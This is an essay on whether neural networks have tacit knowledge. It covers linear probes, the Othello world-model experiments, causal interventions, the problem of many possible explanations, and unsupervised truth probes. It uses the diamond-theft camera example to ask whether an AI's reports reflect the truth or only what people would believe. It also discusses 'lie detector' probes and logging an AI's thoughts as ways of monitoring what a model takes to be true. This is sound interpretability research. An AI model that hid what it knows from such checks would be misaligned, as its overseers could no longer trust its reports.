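We could test whether a network that predicts camera footage knows that the diamond is gone by looking for an internal state that records the theft and affects the predictions. Researchers can read every number in a network while it runs and change any of them, but they still have to decide what to count as knowledge. For people, Evans and Davies required a shared cause, such as the 15-rule reader's single state for an initial "b".

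### Davies's objection and Budding's reply

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies argued that typical neural networks don't meet this standard. Budding thinks that language models can meet a slightly weaker one. She divides Davies's standard into three constraints and illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

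1. Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must represent something.
2. Causal systematicity: if several inputs are alike in meaning, as all sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location are, a single mechanism must help to produce the responses to all of them.
3. Syntactic structure: those inputs must share a property that engages this mechanism. ("Syntactic" refers here to the form of the network's internal patterns, not to grammar.)

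Language models easily meet the constraint of semantic description, because their inputs and outputs are words.

Davies's objection was about syntactic structure. In most networks, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism.

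Budding replies that the shared property needn't be identical in every case. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. She thinks it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have similar embeddings.

Closeness seems too weak, though. "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" occur in similar contexts, yet the network has to map them to different cities. There may be a simpler answer to Davies. Before a transformer uses context, it gives a word the same embedding wherever it occurs, apart from information about its position, so "coffee" starts out the same in both phrases. But this helps only if the inputs share a word, and a sentence about "the tallest thing on the Champ de Mars" refers to the Eiffel Tower without naming it.

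Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied where language models store facts. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it stopped answering correctly, then restored one part at a time to see which brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then rewrote the weights of one such layer, for example so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new answer to rewordings of the question, and its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what we would expect if one mechanism had produced all its answers about the tower's location.

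Budding's weakest step is inferring from the edit's success that the edited layer was the common cause. Budding acknowledges that Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit facts just as successfully in other layers. A diversion sign can send all the traffic to Rome from anywhere on the road, but it doesn't follow that an earlier sign in the same spot had been sending the traffic to Paris. Budding also uses the same editing experiments to show that closeness is an adequate substitute for a shared property, so two of the three constraints rest largely on one kind of evidence.

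Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) found that editing methods often fail to update other facts that follow from the new one. For instance, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still place it in France. A model that fails to draw such conclusions has something more like one of Stich's isolated states than a belief.

Budding calls a model's knowledge tacit when an observer can't simply read it from the system's code. But a model that can say where the Eiffel Tower is has explicit knowledge in the ordinary sense. Her argument shows at most that a network can have the kind of causal structure that Evans and Davies require. To show that a network tacitly knew the "wanna" rule, we would need a similar experiment on grammar, in which changing one state altered the network's judgments about questions with "wanna" but not its other judgments.

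### What a probe can read

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small model trained to extract specific information from a network's internal activity. In a linear probe, the simplest common kind, training finds a weight for each unit. The probe multiplies each unit's activity by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is high enough. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the network's activity contains the information.

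A probe may find information that the network does not use. Suppose a network takes two numbers, a and b, copies each into its own unit, and outputs only the copy of a. A probe can read b perfectly, but b has no effect on the network's output.

A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. With enough training, a probe could detect a cat from the raw pixels of a photograph, but this would not show that the pixels contain knowledge about cats. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for one form of this problem. They gave each word an arbitrary label, which the network could not have learned, and trained probes to predict both these labels and real parts of speech. Probes with an extra layer predicted the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, so they must have been memorising the label for each word. Linear probes predicted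 parts of speech about as well as the larger probes but did much worse on the arbitrary labels, so their success is better evidence of what the network represents.

Such control tasks limit how much of a probe's accuracy can be attributed to the probe itself, but they can't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Researchers also tried to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but they never settled how powerful a probe should be, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025).

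### Changing the board in Othello

An intervention, a deliberate change to a network's internal state, can show whether the network uses the information. The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, the trapped discs change colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so working out which moves are legal requires knowing the colours of the discs.

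In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as "A4", from millions of games. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. Its task was to predict legal moves, not good ones, and it almost always succeeded. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

A probe with an extra layer could read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error rate under 2%. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned. The researchers then edited the activity until the probe read a different board, for example with one disc changed from black to white, and compared the network's next predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position,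 against 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, so the network's predictions depended on its internal board and not just on memorized sequences of moves.

Linear probes did badly at first, with error rates above 20%. Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which makes sense because it has to predict both players' moves. The earlier probes had looked for black and white. When the researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead, a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly, and they could change the network's predicted moves with equally simple edits to its activations. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher has described the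 information in the wrong terms.

The result doesn't seem limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learned the board layout, with very similar internal features.

The network infers the internal board from the moves, but this leaves open what premise it uses. It might have a general rule that a new disc flips any line of discs it traps. But *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that it has many local rules of thumb instead. For example, one unit becomes active if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and then helps to mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The unit doesn't do the same for other parts of the board.

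| | One general rule | Many local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the internal board | Changes the predicted moves | Changes the predicted moves |
| Damaging the state for one rule | Causes errors all over the board | Causes errors on a few squares |
| Moving a familiar pattern to a new part of the board | Makes no difference | May cause errors |
| Correcting one mistake by changing that state | Corrects similar mistakes elsewhere | Leaves similar mistakes elsewhere |

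The editing experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts, because both allow the board to affect the moves. The unit for A4 is evidence for local rules, but the researchers couldn't rule out a general rule as well. If the network has only local rules, it resembles a reader with a separate mechanism for "b" before each vowel. The network knows where the discs are, but it may not know the rule of Othello that explains why they are there.

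### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can change a network's output as predicted even though the edited state normally plays no part in producing it. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023. Here is a simple case. A network has an input x, which is 0 or 1, and three units:

- P = x
- Q = 0, whatever x is
- R = x

The output is 2Q + R, which normally equals x. P + Q also normally equals x, so a researcher might take this sum to be the network's record of x. To test this, she sets x to 0 and adds ½ to both P and Q, raising their sum from 0 to 1. The output becomes 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, as if x had been 1. But normally only R carries information about x to the output, because P has no connection to the output and Q stays at 0 unless someone interferes with it.

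In this case she could discover the mistake by editing P and Q separately. Changing P does nothing, and Q carries no information about x. Checking every combination of units in a large network is harder.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports that defenders of the method Makelov and colleagues criticised replied partly that it still lets researchers predict and control what the network does. That is a good answer if we only want control, but the attribution principle is about the premise from which a system actually derived its conclusion. An edit that opens up an unused route to the output doesn't identify that premise.

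### Many explanations of one small network

Even if every edit works for the right reason, several explanations may fit. For example, a network that computes XOR should output yes if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. We could build this network by hand from two units, M = a + b and N = max(0, a + b − 1), and have it output yes if M − 2N is more than ½.

| Inputs | M | N | M − 2N | Answer |
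|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

On a counting account, M records how many inputs are 1, and the network outputs yes if the count is one. On a logical account, M records whether at least one input is 1, N records whether both are, and the network outputs yes if M's condition holds but N's doesn't. Both accounts give the right answer for every combination of inputs.

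We can tell the counting and logical accounts apart by running the network on 0 and 1 but giving M the value it has for 1 and 1. The counting account predicts that the answer will change to no, because the count is now two. The logical account predicts that it will stay yes, because at least one input is 1 in both cases. M − 2N is now 2 − 0 = 2, so the network's output is yes. All the other swaps fit the logical account too. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and it provides the sort of evidence that Quine couldn't find in speakers' verdicts.

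Trained networks are much less tidy. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of three units to compute XOR, which was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, parts of the network that gave all the right answers when the rest was removed. They then looked for ways to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, so that the labels fitted together. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

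One unit can have several labels. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit whose activity is a + b has the values 0, 1 and 2. If we treat anything above ½ as "true", the unit computes OR, and if we treat only values above 1½ as "true", it computes AND. The labels of the other units rule out some of these choices but often leave several.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

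Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened each layer from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and under 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it had less spare capacity, but training on more than four reduced them little further. The researchers also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

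Some of this variety is harmless. A part that can do the job alone needn't be the part that does it in the whole network, and a rule stored in two places is still the same rule. The matches to two different algorithms are more troubling, because both were found in the intact network and the algorithms have different intermediate steps. A network might contain the steps of both, in which case both descriptions would be partly right. But then we couldn't say that deduction by one of them is the only explanation of the answers.

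Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest explanation would solve the problem of multiple explanations, since it could mean dismissing a completely different one because it involves one more unit. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter, and testing it by several criteria instead of one. Both suggestions seem sensible, though nobody has shown that they would leave only one explanation. The experiments used tiny networks and simple tasks, so large language models may be different, but the researchers reasonably say that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

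### Maps that fit any algorithm

Interchange interventions require a map showing which internal activity corresponds to each step of an algorithm. In the simplest maps, each step has its own units. In a linear map, a step can also correspond to a weighted sum of many units. A non-linear map can combine the units in almost any way, as long as the combination is reversible.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task if we allow any reversible map. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in each layer, and that for every output, each layer has some possible activity that would lead to it. The map can then, in effect, identify the input from the activity, look up what the algorithm would do, and choose activity that gives the required output. The swaps all turn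 out as predicted, but the map, not the network, is carrying out the algorithm.

If the rule reader and the list reader were networks of this kind, we could find the 15 rules and the 125 memorised pronunciations in each. Evans's test would then no longer distinguish the two readers.

The researchers also showed that a computer can often learn such maps. In one task, a network received four items and had to say whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With a complex map, over 80% of swaps came out as the algorithm predicted, even when the network was untrained. In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named and picks the other one. Only the larger models learned the task,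 but the researchers found maps that fitted this algorithm to models of every size, and the fit was perfect for untrained models.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in 1988. He claimed that even a rock carries out every program of a certain kind, if we may decide which of its states count as which steps. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that to carry out a program, a rock must also be disposed to respond correctly in situations that never arise, and that different parts of the program's state must correspond to different parts of the rock. Interchange interventions test what would happen in other situations, but an unrestricted map still passes by redefining what counts as a part.

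So we need to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. This gave more believable results in the task about Juana. Linear maps improved roughly as the largest model learned the task, and fit almost perfectly only once it was fully trained. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction in general. Relying on it too heavily can mislead us. In Othello, a linear probe for black and white missed a board that the network was using, although changing what the probe was trained to detect solved the problem.

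A more promising restriction is that a map must work for examples unlike those used to find it. When the researchers tested a non-linear map on sentences with new names, it fit poorly. If it had captured the model's own way of distinguishing givers from receivers, it should have worked for those names too, just as a rule reader who learned from "bag", "fip" and "mut" should be able to pronounce "bat". But this restriction doesn't settle the question, because we still have to decide which new examples a genuine rule ought to cover.

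### What a model takes to be true

Some researchers have tried to find out whether a language model takes a statement to be true, regardless of what the model says. Their methods might help with the camera network, since we could check whether it represents "The diamond is still there" as true. The simplest method is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But like the reporter for the camera network, the probe might learn only what people would believe.

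In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed doing without labels. Instead, they relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and gave both versions to a language model. They then searched for a linear probe that gave each version a score between 0 and 1 and kept the following total as low as possible:

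(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is zero if the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always giving ½, so the second term penalises scores near ½. The total is zero only if one version scores 1 and the other scores 0. Before the search, the researchers removed the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, so that the probe couldn't just detect the word "yes".

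Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It remained accurate even when a misleading prompt caused a model to answer wrongly. So the models' internal activity contained information about the right answers that their words didn't reflect.

Truth passes this test, but so does any other way of sorting questions into two groups, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023. We could give "yes" a score of 1 for every question in one group and 0 for every question in the other, and score "no" the other way round. For 100 questions, there are 2^100 ways of doing this, and only one of them always gives the true answer a score of 1. Requiring a linear probe excludes most of the others in practice, but not all.

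Farquhar and colleagues tested the search for a probe whose answers are consistent by adding an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to the text. The search often found a probe that detected the word instead of the right answer. When the text mentioned the opinion of someone called Alice, the search often found a probe that detected her opinion. What a person would believe is as consistent as the truth, because someone who believes a statement will usually reject its negation.

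Probes trained on labelled statements can fail even on simple negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes that did well on ordinary statements often did badly on their negations. A probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" can hardly be detecting truth. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024. They found one direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", and another that also separates them but points the opposite way for negations. A probe trained only on ordinary statements may learn a mixture of the two.

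Interventions give us better evidence that a model uses such a state. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's activity along a direction found by a probe, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This shows that the direction affects whether the model treats a statement as true, at least for the simple statements they tested. But the direction might represent what most people would say rather than what is true, since nearly everyone agrees about which city is in which country. To find out which it represents, we would need to test statements that the model gets right and most people get wrong.

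### Knowing an answer and not giving it

A model may also represent the right answer to a question without producing it. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues measured this in *Inside-Out* (2025). For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and scored them in two ways. One score was external, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer. The other was internal and came from a probe trained to recognise correct answers. They then paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge of the answer as the proportion of pairs in which the correct one scores higher. Three correct wordings and four wrong answers make 12 pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in nine of them, the model's knowledge is 0.75.

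They define a model as having hidden knowledge if its internal score is higher than its external one. All three models they tested had some, and the internal score was on average 40% higher than the external one, for example 0.7 rather than 0.5. In the most extreme cases, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

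This is only partly like a speaker's knowledge of the "wanna" rule. Someone who knows an actor's name but can't recall it may recognise it at once when a friend suggests it. Similarly, the probe assesses an answer it is given, so its success shows that the model's activity distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but not that the model could have produced the right answer unaided. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, so it can show that the information is readable from the activity without showing that the model uses it. To test that, researchers would have to edit the activity and see whether the model became more likely to give the answer.

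*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes the more ambitious goal of interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or assigning a probability to its being hot. Chalmers calls one of the main challenges "thought logging", which means building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

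A log like this would have to record more than which subjects are active. Suppose a probe detects both "diamond" and "stolen" in the camera network. The network might represent that someone has stolen the diamond, that nobody has, or that a person watching the footage would think so. Even if we knew which, we would still need to know how the network uses that representation. If changing it altered only the predicted footage, it might be a step in a calculation, isolated from everything else, like Stich's subdoxastic states. If changing it also altered the network's answers about where the diamond is, what the thief will do next and whether to call the police, we would have much better reason to call it a belief.
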